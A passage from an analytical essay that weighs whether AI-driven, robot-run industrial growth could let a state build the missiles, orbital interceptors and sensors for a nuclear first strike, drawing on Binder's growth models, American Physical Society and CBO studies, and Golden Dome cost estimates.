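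*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar payback calculation and suggests that the number of robots could double within months, but only if the time needed to build factories does not limit growth. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years.

Davidson and Hadshar's main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". Their estimates also assume that robot owners reinvest everything. Replying to a critic who found the note too cautious, one of them acknowledged this and pointed out that people today consume 80 per cent of output and reinvest only 20 per cent. If that continued, doublings would take five times as long, so a one-year doubling would take five years, the top of Pimpale's range for fielding a whole first-strike arsenal.

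### An economy that copies itself

Binder's calculation covers the whole supply chain. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Each table is a grid showing what every industry buys from every other. One entry might give the electricity that aluminium smelters use, and another the aluminium that goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. Military planners began using this method early in the Cold War to study how fast industry could mobilise.

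A toy economy with two sectors, steel and machines, shows how such tables yield a growth rate. Robots run everything, and nothing wears out. A machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory makes two new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel.

Suppose there are 100 machines. If 50 make steel, they produce 1,000 tonnes a year, which is exactly what the other 50 need to build 100 new machines. The number of machines then doubles every year, to 200, then 400. With any other split, the economy grows more slowly. If 60 machines made steel, the other 40 could build only 80 new ones, and 400 tonnes of steel would be left over.

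If every machine needed its own human operator and the country had only 120 operators, growth would stop at 120 machines. Binder thinks the supply of human workers is what has always limited physical production. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes this kind of limit mathematically for inputs in general. When an economy can no longer get more of one input, its growth can drop from faster than exponential to slower than exponential.

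Delays slow growth without stopping it. Suppose each machine builds one more every year, but each new machine takes an extra year to install. The number working next year is then the number working this year plus the number that were working last year, because each of last year's machines built one that will be ready next year. Growth falls from 100 per cent a year to about 62 per cent, and doubling takes about 17 months instead of 12.

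The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the best split for any number of goods. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes the problem as finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow while still making enough of every good, when each good has a fixed recipe and nothing comes from outside. Binder applied this to the 2017 American tables, which cover 402 industries, and found that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

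The first part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how much each assumption matters. These figures are for plants running around the clock, as in a wartime emergency. Each row adds to the ones above it. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
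| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The result depends more on what people consume than on what robots cost, at least within the range Binder considers likely. His central case assumes a robot body costs $30,000. A robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn that back in six weeks.

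Binder writes in his article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not significantly affect the growth rate. That is hard to reconcile with his technical table, where the same change lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. A tenfold rise would put a robot body at $300,000, and he says humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so his pessimistic case assumes robot prices close to today's.

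The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change. Factories without people need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and they can use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. With these changes, Binder calculates doubling times of four to eight months. The calculation excludes all regulatory time and order backlogs, but includes physical processes that cannot be sped up, such as concrete setting and furnace linings curing.

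### Getting from today's economy to that one

These growth rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output but would make up 17 per cent in the mix that would grow fastest. In the toy example, if 80 of the 100 machines could not be moved out of steelworks, the other 20 could build only 40 new machines in the first year, however much steel was available.

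Binder models the transition in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, holding consumption at its present level. Production of machinery and metal doubles within months because it starts so small. Electricity takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. He treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size and expects overall production to take several years to double. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year if plants run around the clock.

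A government in an arms race could make robot-run factories grow faster by cutting consumption to invest more. Investing more than about 70 per cent of output brings no faster growth, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most.

This model's timeline starts when robots can already do all the work. If that happened in 2035, the electricity supply would double around 2039. Pimpale expects his cheaper hardware by the mid-2030s, even without such robots or the added electricity.

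### Objections to the growth models

Some economists expect much slower growth. In a paper they call very preliminary, Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks with "weak links", where output depends heavily on the tasks people still do slowly. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They used ChatGPT to help estimate the pace of automation, and they call this the weakest part of their work.

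Binder responds to the weak-link argument by calculating that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This works for tasks that most people can learn, but less well for a task such as inspecting rocket motors for cracks, because few people can do that and training more takes time.

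The two sides are mostly answering different questions, since Jones and Tonetti ask how gradually automation will arrive, while Binder assumes it has arrived and asks what follows. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows rapid growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but that this is a claim about technology, not economics.

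Another reader asked who would buy so much output. Someone else replied that rival powers could use it in an arms race, which has no natural limit. Demand is the smallest obstacle to a first-strike build-up.

### Whether weapons would double too

Binder's tables cannot show whether missile production would keep up with everything else, because he has purchasing data for nearly 400 industries but capital data for only about 70 broader groups. He gives each industry the average for its group, so he assumes that a rocket-motor plant, with its ovens and blast walls, needs the same capital per dollar of output as the other industries in its group.

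Readers raised the same problem about computer chips in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One suspected that chip factories, which are complex and slow to build, would hold back everything else. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital and that building more capacity could make up for long delays. He granted that his model might obscure a chip bottleneck by grouping chips into a larger sector. The reader answered that the outcome depended on whether heavy spending could speed up such an industry.

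Propellant could also limit how fast interceptor production grows. If most output doubles every year but rocket-motor output doubles only every two years, then after four years the economy makes 16 times as much of most things but only four times as many motors. A company that started at 1,000 interceptors a year could then make at most 4,000 a year, even with 16 times as much steel and electronics.

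A state with so many spare machines would probably use them to build more propellant plants, perhaps dozens at once. If robots built the plants in six months and testing the first motors took another 18, the plants would add nothing to output for two years, and then output would jump. So a scarce part would mostly delay the attacker by a fixed time, rather than permanently limit growth. The delay would be longest for parts that depend on slow physical processes, such as growing crystals for infrared detectors or cooling the glass for large mirrors. New warheads need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which both require special plants, but the United States could use warheads from its reserve instead.

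Missiles also make up a tiny part of the economy, so the attacker could send its first million robots and its new machine tools straight to the missile factories, without waiting four years for electricity to double.

Building missiles would slow growth elsewhere, because a missile produces nothing. Suppose a missile takes the same inputs as a machine in the toy economy, and the state wants as many missiles as possible after five years. It would have about 660 if it spent half its output on missiles from the start, but 1,600 if it built only machines for four years and only missiles in the fifth. The larger arsenal would arrive all at once, with no time to find and fix faults in early missiles. Until then, a rival would see many new factories and power stations but few new weapons.

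### What a two-year head start is worth

Binder writes that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production", and that such an economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. If both states start at the same size and double every d years, a head start of h years makes the leader 2^(h/d) times as large. A two-year head start therefore makes the leader four times as large if the economies double every year. The ratio is a little over three with Binder's estimate of a 14-month doubling time, which includes delays, and 1.9 with his 26-month estimate, which also includes consumption.

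The advantage is even smaller during the transition. In Binder's model, electricity doubles after 4.3 years if plants keep their present hours. A rival that started two years later would by then be 2.3 years into the same transition and would have grown somewhat, so the leader would produce less than twice as much as the rival. A fourfold advantage would come later, if at all, and only if the rival stayed two years behind throughout.

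The rival may also start with a larger industrial base. If it were twice the size of the leader's, the leader would need one extra doubling to draw level. Binder found no reliable Chinese data, but he told one reader that under full automation he would expect China's economy to grow somewhat faster than America's, because China's uses more labour and less machinery. The episode notes for Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raise the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

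### What robots would do to the earlier limits

Capable robots would strengthen Pimpale's claim about cost more than his other claims. In the earlier calculation, where bought parts made up half of the cost of revenues, free desk work cut costs by a factor of 2.9 for Rocket Lab and 5.5 for Firefly. Suppose that hands-on labour made up another quarter and raw materials the last quarter. Binder estimates that robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8 per cent of the present wage. At that price, the two factors would rise to about 5.4 and 10. Pimpale leaves such robots out of his forecast, but his tenfold cut looks much more plausible with them.

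Robots would speed up testing less. If a round of building and testing takes a year and half of that is hands-on work, robots that did the hands-on half three times as fast by working through the night would cut the round to eight months. Five rounds would then take a little over three years instead of five. Robots would still have to fly each missile to find the next fault, and they could not rehearse the whole strike any better than people could.

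Robots could greatly shorten the time needed to build factories. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could put up large industrial buildings in three to six months. That would remove most of China's current advantage in construction if only the United States had the robots, and increase it if only China did. Lockheed would also not need to find and train hundreds of new workers in Arkansas.

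Robots would also suit dangerous work. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Operators could accept a higher risk of explosion in a propellant plant with nobody inside, although its buildings would still have to be far apart.

### What robots can do now

Industrial robots have been stronger and more precise than people for more than half a century, so the robot arms themselves are not the main problem. But engineers had to program every movement in advance. Newer systems learn from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. As of August 2026, they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, according to Binder. He also says that current AI is not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

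The number of robots is small too. Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots made by May 2025, and more than half of those were probably for social interaction and companionship. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. These prices are not evidence that either robot could do a factory worker's job.

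## What interceptors and missiles would cost

AI and robots could make each interceptor cheaper, but the attacker's total cost also depends on how many it needs. That number varies greatly with when in a missile's flight the interceptors try to hit it.

### Boost, midcourse and terminal defence

*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, divides the flight of an intercontinental missile into three phases. The study covers only attacks from North Korea, but the phases are the same for any long-range missile.

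The boost phase is the three to five minutes when the missile's engines burn. Satellites can easily detect the exhaust, and the warheads and decoys are still on board, so one hit can stop all of them. But missiles are usually launched from deep inside enemy territory or somewhere in an ocean, where it is hard to get an interceptor in time. Some planners want interceptors in orbit for this reason.

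In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defence time for more than one attempt, and interceptors at a few sites can protect a whole country. But each warhead is now a separate target, and a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. The 44 interceptors that protect the United States today work in this phase.

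The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, about 100 kilometres up, and lasts less than a minute. Air drag separates the decoys from the warheads, but an interceptor can protect only a small area around its base. Pimpale gives the example of Sprint, an American interceptor of the 1970s. It reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds, but a large city might still have needed several batteries.

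He proposes cheap ground-based interceptors for the midcourse phase and about 100,000 orbiting ones for the boost phase.

### Eight shots at every warhead

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a first strike misses one submarine with 48 warheads. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the defence needs about a 99.8 per cent chance of stopping each one, because 0.998^48 is about 0.9.

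At the 55 per cent hit rate Pimpale cites, the chance that s independent shots all miss is 0.45^s. It takes eight shots to bring that chance below the 0.22 per cent the defence can allow. Eight shots at each of 48 warheads would take 384 interceptors. If the United States fired its 44 interceptors at 44 different warheads, it would stop 24 on average, and the other 24 would arrive.

In 2017 President Trump claimed that missile interception succeeds 97 per cent of the time, a figure Pimpale traces to firing several interceptors at the same warhead. Even if that figure were right, the chance of stopping all 48 warheads would be 23 per cent.

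The defence could manage with fewer interceptors if they were more accurate, or if it could wait to see which shots had missed:

| Method | Interceptors for 48 warheads |
|---|---|
| 55% hit rate, eight shots at once | 384 |
| 55% hit rate, four shots, then four more at any warhead still flying | about 200 on average |
| 80% hit rate, four shots at once | 192 |
| 90% hit rate, three shots at once | 144 |

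The second method doesn't require better interceptors. After four shots at each of the 48 warheads, about two warheads would remain, and firing four more shots at each of those would take only about eight interceptors. But the defence would need enough time for two waves, and sensors that could reliably tell a hit from a miss.

Two layers of defence would also help. If orbiting interceptors stopped 95.3 per cent of the warheads and ground-based ones stopped 95.3 per cent of the rest, together they would stop 99.8 per cent. All these figures assume that misses are independent and that the defence can tell warheads from decoys.

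Pimpale suggests picking out the warheads by hitting every object with a laser pulse. The pulse would vaporise a little of each object's surface, which would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. This takes much less power than destroying a missile. Lamb and colleagues do not expect any laser to be able to destroy a missile during its boost phase by 2040. The same study cites a congressional estimate of about $100 million for a 60-kilowatt military laser and up to $200 million for one of about 250 kilowatts.

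### Interceptors on the ground

The current ground-based interceptor costs about $70 million, according to 2011 testimony by the head of the Missile Defense Agency. Pimpale expects AI-assisted engineering to cut that to about $3 million, a factor of 23. But the silo that houses each interceptor would still cost about $21 million, so the combined cost would fall from about $91 million to about $24 million, a factor of only 3.8.

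His reply is that cheap interceptors could share launch sites in batteries. The last row of this table supposes that ten of them share the cost of one silo:

| | Interceptor | Share of silo | Total for one | Total for 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $70 million | $21 million | $91 million | $35 billion |
| AI-assisted, one per silo | $3 million | $21 million | $24 million | $9.2 billion |
| AI-assisted, ten per silo | $3 million | $2.1 million | $5.1 million | $2 billion |

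Sharing cuts the cost of the whole package to about one-eighteenth of what it is today. One enemy warhead could then destroy ten interceptors on the ground, but an attacker would have less reason to worry about that if its first strike had gone well.

Enough interceptors to deal with one missed submarine, shown in the first row, would cost $35 billion at today's prices, less than 5 per cent of annual US defence spending. The United States could already afford them without AI. In 1967 it planned the Sentinel system, with 672 interceptors, though these carried nuclear warheads and didn't need a direct hit. So cost cannot be the main reason the country has only 44 interceptors today. American governments have wanted a defence against a few North Korean missiles, and nobody has shown that more of the same interceptors would work against missiles from a Russian or Chinese submarine if those missiles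 also released good decoys.

Cost matters more for larger attacks. Pimpale thinks it highly likely that improved interceptors could handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of hitting, a defender would need about ten per warhead, or 3,200 in all, for a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 320 warheads. Those interceptors would cost about $290 billion at today's price and $77 billion at Pimpale's, which assumes one interceptor per silo. He would also put many kill vehicles on each rocket. An earlier American programme studied kill vehicles that weighed as little as ten pounds. With ten on each rocket, 320 rockets could carry all 3,200.

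He thinks a company like SpaceX could probably build the present interceptor for a quarter of the price without AI, so AI would have to cut the price by another factor of six to reach his figure of $3 million. That figure has two parts, and the evidence is better for the rocket. He compares it with Rocket Lab's Electron, which cost $5.7 million per launch in 2024, and expects AI to lower the price of a similar rocket to between $1 million and $2 million.

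That leaves between $1 million and $2 million for the kill vehicle. The most recent type cost about $39 million in 2010, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026). The kill vehicle therefore accounts for more than half of the interceptor's price and would have to become at least 20 times cheaper. Pimpale argues that its technology dates from the 1990s and that its performance depends heavily on software. Both points suggest that AI could make it more accurate, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could lower the cost of its infrared sensor, small thrusters and assembly.

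The SM-3 IIA, a ship-launched interceptor that also hits its targets in space, is still expensive despite regular production. Each one used to cost the Pentagon about $27 million and will cost nearly $30 million in 2027.

### Why a defence in orbit needs so many

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a launch to intercept the missile. Stein and colleagues calculate how many interceptors the defence needs with a method that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990.

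Let v be the interceptor's speed after firing, and t the time between its firing and the end of the missile's boost phase. The interceptor can reach any point within a distance vt, which is a circle with an area of π(vt)². The Earth's surface has an area of 4πR², where R is 6,371 kilometres. If the interceptors are spread evenly, then for each one within reach of the launch the defence needs about

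(2R / vt)²

in orbit. At 4 kilometres a second, with 160 seconds to spare, an interceptor can reach 640 kilometres, and the formula gives 396. A constellation that covers only lower latitudes needs fewer, but submarines can patrol in the Arctic.

The time t is the missile's burn time minus the release time, which is how long the defence takes to detect the launch, identify it and decide to fire. The table gives the number of interceptors in orbit for one shot at one missile, with a 4-kilometre-a-second interceptor:

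| Missile's burn time | Release time 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 seconds (large liquid-fuel missile) | 190 | 220 | 250 |
| 190 seconds (solid-fuel missile) | 330 | 400 | 480 |
| 100 seconds (possible fast-burning missile) | 1,400 | 2,100 | 3,400 |

AI might cut the release time from 30 seconds to 15 by identifying the launch faster. That would shrink the constellation needed against a typical solid-fuel missile by about a sixth, and against a fast-burning one by about a third. Stein and colleagues note that a 15-second release leaves practically no time for anyone to decide, so the system might shoot at a peaceful space launch. That risk would probably matter less to a state that had just started a nuclear war.

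A faster interceptor can reach farther, so fewer are needed, but each one needs much more propellant. The number needed falls as 1/v², where v is the interceptor's speed. The mass of each grows as e^(v/c), where c is the speed of its exhaust, about 2.8 kilometres a second for the usual propellants. The total mass in orbit is therefore proportional to e^(v/c)/v², which is lowest when v = 2c, or 5.6 kilometres a second. Stein and colleagues reach a similar result with a fuller model, in which interceptors at 6 kilometres a second are the cheapest and those at 4 cost only slightly more. Better software cannot change this result much, because the propellant's chemistry sets the exhaust speed.

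The same reasoning supports the one-tonne interceptor in Pimpale's calculation. David Wright, a physicist whose estimates Stein and colleagues use, estimates that the kill vehicle weighs 95 kilograms with its propellant. Accelerating it to 5.6 kilometres a second takes a rocket of about 700 kilograms, and the satellite that houses it adds about 40 per cent, bringing the total to just under a tonne. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed interceptors of 40 to 80 kilograms, which Wright considers far too light.

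Other estimates of the number of interceptors needed in orbit are higher than the simplified formula gives. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief, calculates about 950 for each missile in a salvo. According to a comparison by the Arms Control Association, the American Physical Society study found that stopping one solid-fuel missile would take 1,600, even with no time allowed for deciding whether to fire. Stein and colleagues' model assumes that an interceptor reaches full speed instantly, which makes its estimates too low.

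Whether 100,000 orbiting interceptors could stop the missiles from a submarine that a first strike missed depends on what share of the interceptors would be within reach. If the submarine had 16 missiles, a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all would take seven shots at each, or 112 interceptors within reach. This assumes the same 55 per cent hit rate for orbiting interceptors, although none has a test record. The defence would need about 44,000 in orbit if one in 396 is within reach, or 179,000 if only one in 1,600 is. Pimpale's figure of 100,000 falls between the two, but he reaches it by assuming 10,000 interceptors for each of ten missiles.

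Much also depends on how fast the submarine fires. Pimpale assumes one missile a minute. A satellite in low orbit travels about 450 kilometres in a minute, so new interceptors would keep arriving between launches. But in 1991 a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in under four minutes, and at that pace the defence would have to rely mostly on the interceptors already overhead.

### The price of 100,000 interceptors

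For the price of orbiting interceptors, Pimpale multiplies 100,000 satellites of one tonne by $100 a kilogram for launch, and adds $100,000 for each interceptor. That gives $10 billion for each part, or $20 billion altogether. The launch price assumes that SpaceX can reuse its new Starship rocket as planned. He gives $1,600 a kilogram for launches on the Falcon 9, and his own reading of the historical record puts an interceptor at around $1 million. The total changes like this:

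| | Launch at $100 per kilogram | Launch at $1,600 per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor at $100,000 | $20 billion | $170 billion |
| Interceptor at $1 million | $110 billion | $260 billion |

Cheaper launch would account for $150 billion of the fall from $260 billion to $20 billion, and cheaper interceptors for the other $90 billion. More than half of the savings would therefore come from a rocket that SpaceX is developing anyway and that other states might eventually copy.

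The figure of $1 million comes from Brilliant Pebbles, an orbital defence that the United States planned in the late 1980s and cancelled in 1993. Stein and colleagues cite the costs that government auditors reported in March 1991 for 4,600 of these interceptors, or pebbles: $1.6 billion for the pebbles, $0.9 billion for the satellites that would house them, and $3.9 billion for management, integration and other fees. Pimpale uses only the $1.6 billion. Including the satellites brings the cost to $1.3 million per pebble in 2026 dollars, and adding the fees brings it to $3.4 million. At $3.4 million each, 100,000 interceptors would cost about $340 billion, excluding launch.

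A pebble was also much smaller than the interceptor he wants to launch. By most estimates, it weighed 40 to 45 kilograms without its satellite, so his calculation combines the price of a pebble with the mass of an interceptor about 20 times heavier. Much of the extra mass is propellant, which is cheap, but a bigger rocket motor still costs more. The plan's designers hoped for a speed of 6 kilometres a second, but an unsuccessful test in 1992 was meant to try out an interceptor capable of only 2.

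Nobody built Brilliant Pebbles in quantity, so all its prices are forecasts. The closest thing to fly was Clementine, a Moon probe that used much of the same technology and cost about $91 million in today's money, excluding launch. The price would have to fall far below that, though a single scientific probe is bound to cost far more than a mass-produced interceptor.

Higher volume alone could account for part of the fall in an interceptor's price from $1.3 million to $100,000. If costs dropped by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, as in Wright's figures for aeroplanes, going from 4,600 units to 100,000 would lower the price to about $500,000. AI would then have to cut it by a further factor of five. Pimpale presents the $100,000 price as a guess, within a range of $50,000 to $200,000, and acknowledges that the sensors and chips may stay expensive.

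The best evidence on the cost of mass-produced satellites comes from Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. Lamb and colleagues cite a plan to build and launch 12,000 satellites with a total mass of 3,000 tonnes for about $10 billion. At that price per tonne, 100,000 tonnes of interceptors would cost about $330 billion. Interceptors may cost more per tonne than internet satellites, because they need kill vehicles and a failure could let a warhead through.

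Even at $20 billion, the cost-exchange ratio might favour the victim. Lamb and colleagues put the price of an additional missile at about $20 million and estimate that the defence would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match it. To get one shot at the extra missile, the attacker would have to add between 396 and 1,600 interceptors. At Pimpale's price of $200,000 for each interceptor in orbit, these would cost between $80 million and $320 million, or four to 16 times the price of the missile. The ratio applies only to missiles that the victim fires from the same area at about the same time, because missiles on the other side of the world would face different interceptors from the same constellation.

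### Golden Dome

The United States is already working on a defence of this kind, now called Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. The order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles in the boost phase. The government estimates that the whole programme will cost about $185 billion.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, gave a much higher figure in May 2026. Its *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* estimates that a system meeting the order's aims would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has not published a design, so CBO had to create its own, which it called "one illustrative approach", according to PBS News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

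Golden Dome's 7,800 orbiting interceptors would account for more than 60 per cent of its $1.2 trillion cost, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Together they could engage ten missiles at once. Each would cost an average of $22 million, including launch at $500 a kilogram. They would last about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit for 20 years.

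At $22 million each, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion, more than a hundred times his figure. Nearly all of the difference comes from the price of the hardware, since launch makes up less than 5 per cent of CBO's total. In an earlier CBO estimate for smaller constellations, lower launch prices reduced the 20-year cost of the cheapest one from $264 billion to $161 billion, and of the most expensive from $831 billion to $542 billion, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

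Once launch is cheap, almost all the money goes on designing, building and testing the satellites, where Pimpale expects AI to save the most. At a tenth of CBO's price, 100,000 interceptors would cost $220 billion, and replacing a fifth of them each year would cost another $44 billion a year. That is still 11 times his estimate, but a state with an American-sized defence budget could pay it over several years. His claim that a superpower could afford the constellation is therefore more likely to be right than his cost estimate.

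General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, thinks CBO's price is too high. According to ISS Tracker's *Golden Dome chief pushes back on $1.2 trillion CBO estimate*, he says CBO relied on the costs of older military programmes and ignored the newer methods of commercial space companies. The low cost of Starlink satellites gives his objection some support. But Lamb and colleagues know of no case in which the Pentagon has matched the savings of commercial companies on a whole system, and they warn that cheap commercial hardware is often less reliable.

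Guetlein is not relying on the savings, and told lawmakers that the boost-phase interceptors would go into production only if they were affordable (Defense One, 2026). According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*, they are no longer essential to the programme. Without them, CBO's system would cost $448 billion. The Space Force has meanwhile given 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion in total to work on the interceptors, and hopes to demonstrate the technology by 2028. If the companies deliver, the prices in those contracts should be much better evidence of what the interceptors cost than a 1991 forecast.

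### Launching and replacing them

Lifting the constellation's 100,000 tonnes to low orbit would also take about 5,700 Falcon 9 flights, since a Falcon 9 that returns its booster can carry about 17.5 tonnes. SpaceX's Falcon rockets flew a little over 130 times in 2024, and at that rate the launches would take more than 40 years.

Starship would make the launches far more manageable. Elon Musk says it will carry 100 tonnes, which would reduce the total to 1,000 flights, or about four a week for five years. But in May 2026 CBO described such rockets as still under development, and Stein and colleagues base their cost estimates on the Falcon 9. They assume that SpaceX will use Starship mainly for its own Starlink satellites and for data centres in orbit.

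The price an attacker would pay for each launch is also uncertain. Stein and colleagues cite a report that a Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX as little as $15 million, or $857 a kilogram. A customer pays $74 million, or about $4,200 a kilogram, and in 2020 the Air Force was reportedly paying about 50% more than civilian buyers. Launching 100,000 tonnes would cost $86 billion at $857 a kilogram and $420 billion at $4,200 a kilogram.

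The interceptors have to fly low to reach missiles in time, where the thin upper air drags them down. If each lasts five years, a fifth of them would need replacing every year. A state that can launch L interceptors a year can keep at most 5L in orbit. To maintain 100,000, it would have to build and launch 20,000 a year, which would take 200 Starship flights or more than 1,100 Falcon 9 flights.

Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites in orbit, and if they also last about five years, SpaceX must launch about 2,000 a year to maintain the network. An interceptor programme would need ten times as many satellites, and each would be heavier and need a rocket motor from an industry that is already short of capacity. Even if AI designed the interceptor in a week, the programme would still need the same number of satellites, launches and rocket motors.

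The replacements would cost $4 billion a year at Pimpale's prices, or $52 billion a year at $1,600 a kilogram and $1 million an interceptor. An attacker that struck as soon as the constellation was complete could avoid most of this cost, but one that wanted to use the threat of a first strike to extract concessions would have to keep paying for as long as it wanted the threat to last.

### More accurate missiles

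The missiles for the first strike would probably cost much less than the defence. The United States already deploys about five times as many warheads as China has silos. Another 1,000 missiles would cost about $20 billion at the price Lamb and colleagues use, which comes from the American Minuteman III. A newly designed missile would cost more.

Pimpale wants AI to improve accuracy here. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. He cites a 2017 article by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who noted that many countries already had short- and medium-range missiles with a CEP of 50 metres. With that accuracy, a five-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo, and a CEP of 10 to 15 metres would reduce the yield needed to 0.3 kilotons.

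The required yield falls so quickly because the distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its yield. Halving the miss distance therefore cuts the required yield to about an eighth.

Smaller warheads matter mainly because they would produce less fallout. A 1986 study simulated half-megaton explosions at ground level on American missile silos. It estimated that the blast and fire would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people and the fallout 2.2 to 14.9 million. Attacks on bomber bases, which are closer to cities, would immediately kill another 4.2 to 6.7 million. Pimpale's estimate of tens of thousands of deaths with 0.3-kiloton warheads is a rough judgement that isn't based on a similar simulation.

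He considers better guidance highly plausible because he thinks most of the work lies in signal processing and the warhead's built-in software. This is only partly right, because software can correct errors that repeat from flight to flight but can't remove random errors in the instruments that measure rotation and acceleration. A long-range missile uses these instruments to track its speed and position. If the measured speed is off by one centimetre a second when the engines stop, the warhead will drift about 18 metres off course in half an hour.

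The warhead then meets winds and uneven heating as it re-enters the atmosphere. To correct for these, it needs a way to steer and a sensor that works at very high speed while surrounded by hot gas. This is easier for short-range missiles, which fly for a few minutes and re-enter more slowly. AI could help design the steering and interpret the sensor's signals, but engineers would still have to build the hardware and fly it over the full distance.

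Accuracy takes fewer flights to measure than reliability does, because each flight gives a miss distance rather than only a success or a failure. About 25 flights would determine the CEP to within roughly 20 per cent, while showing 99 per cent reliability would take 299 successes in a row.

However, those flights would take place over a test range. A real attack would follow other routes, where small differences in the Earth's gravity could push every warhead off target in the same direction. A large warhead that landed 30 metres off would still destroy the silo, but a 0.3-kiloton warhead probably would not, and if all the missiles shared this error, most of the silos could survive.

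## Whether better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers

More accurate missiles help only if the attacker knows where to aim them. The attacker would need better sensors to find submarines on patrol and launchers that have left their garrisons.

A sensing task is cost-limited if the attacker could do it by buying more of a device that already works. It is physics-limited if the signal is too faint, or too similar to its surroundings, for any number of those devices to pick out. Cheaper production helps only with cost-limited tasks. AI might get around a physical limit by discovering another signal to look for, but that research might fail.

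Many tasks are limited both by physics, which sets how far one sensor can reach, and by money, which sets how many sensors a state can buy. If each sensor covers a circle of radius r, watching an area A takes at least A/(πr²) sensors. If r falls to a tenth of its original value, the state needs a hundred times as many sensors.

### Mobile launchers

A launcher on the road is as visible as any other truck, so the hard part is watching enough road. Satellite cameras can't see at night or through cloud. Radar satellites can do both, because they send out their own radio waves, which pass through cloud. A short antenna normally gives a badly blurred picture, so the satellite records echoes along a stretch of its path, and a computer combines them as if one very long antenna had received them. This technique is called synthetic aperture radar, or SAR. Pimpale reports that commercial SAR satellites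 can show details as small as 25 centimetres. Most SAR satellites used to be unable to image moving vehicles, but better signal processing now lets even commercial ones image moving trucks.

A satellite in low orbit is over any one place for only minutes at a time, so the gap between passes depends on how many satellites there are. Pimpale puts the present gap at about 30 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can go 20 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. With ten times as many satellites, the gap would be three minutes and the circle would cover less than 13 square kilometres.

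If a satellite's radar could reach 1,000 kilometres in every direction, about 160 satellites could keep the whole Earth within range, but each radar can search only a small part of its area at a time. Five or six satellites would be over Russia at any moment, each with some three million square kilometres to cover. At an invented but plausible rate of 10,000 square kilometres a minute, each would need more than five hours to search its area once. Ten times as many satellites would cut that to about half an hour, and an attacker could save more time by watching only the roads around known garrisons. The task is cost-limited, because each extra satellite adds about as much search capacity as the last.

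The United States plans to launch the first satellites of this kind in 2028, according to Pimpale. They will replace the E-8 JSTARS, a radar aircraft that could tell tanks from trucks. Their number and resolution are secret, but continuous coverage is a stated goal. Pimpale thinks both the United States and China could have continuous coverage by 2030. China has published less about its plans. In August 2023 it launched Ludi Tance-4, a radar satellite in a very high orbit that lets it watch the same region for hours. Its resolution is only about 20 metres.

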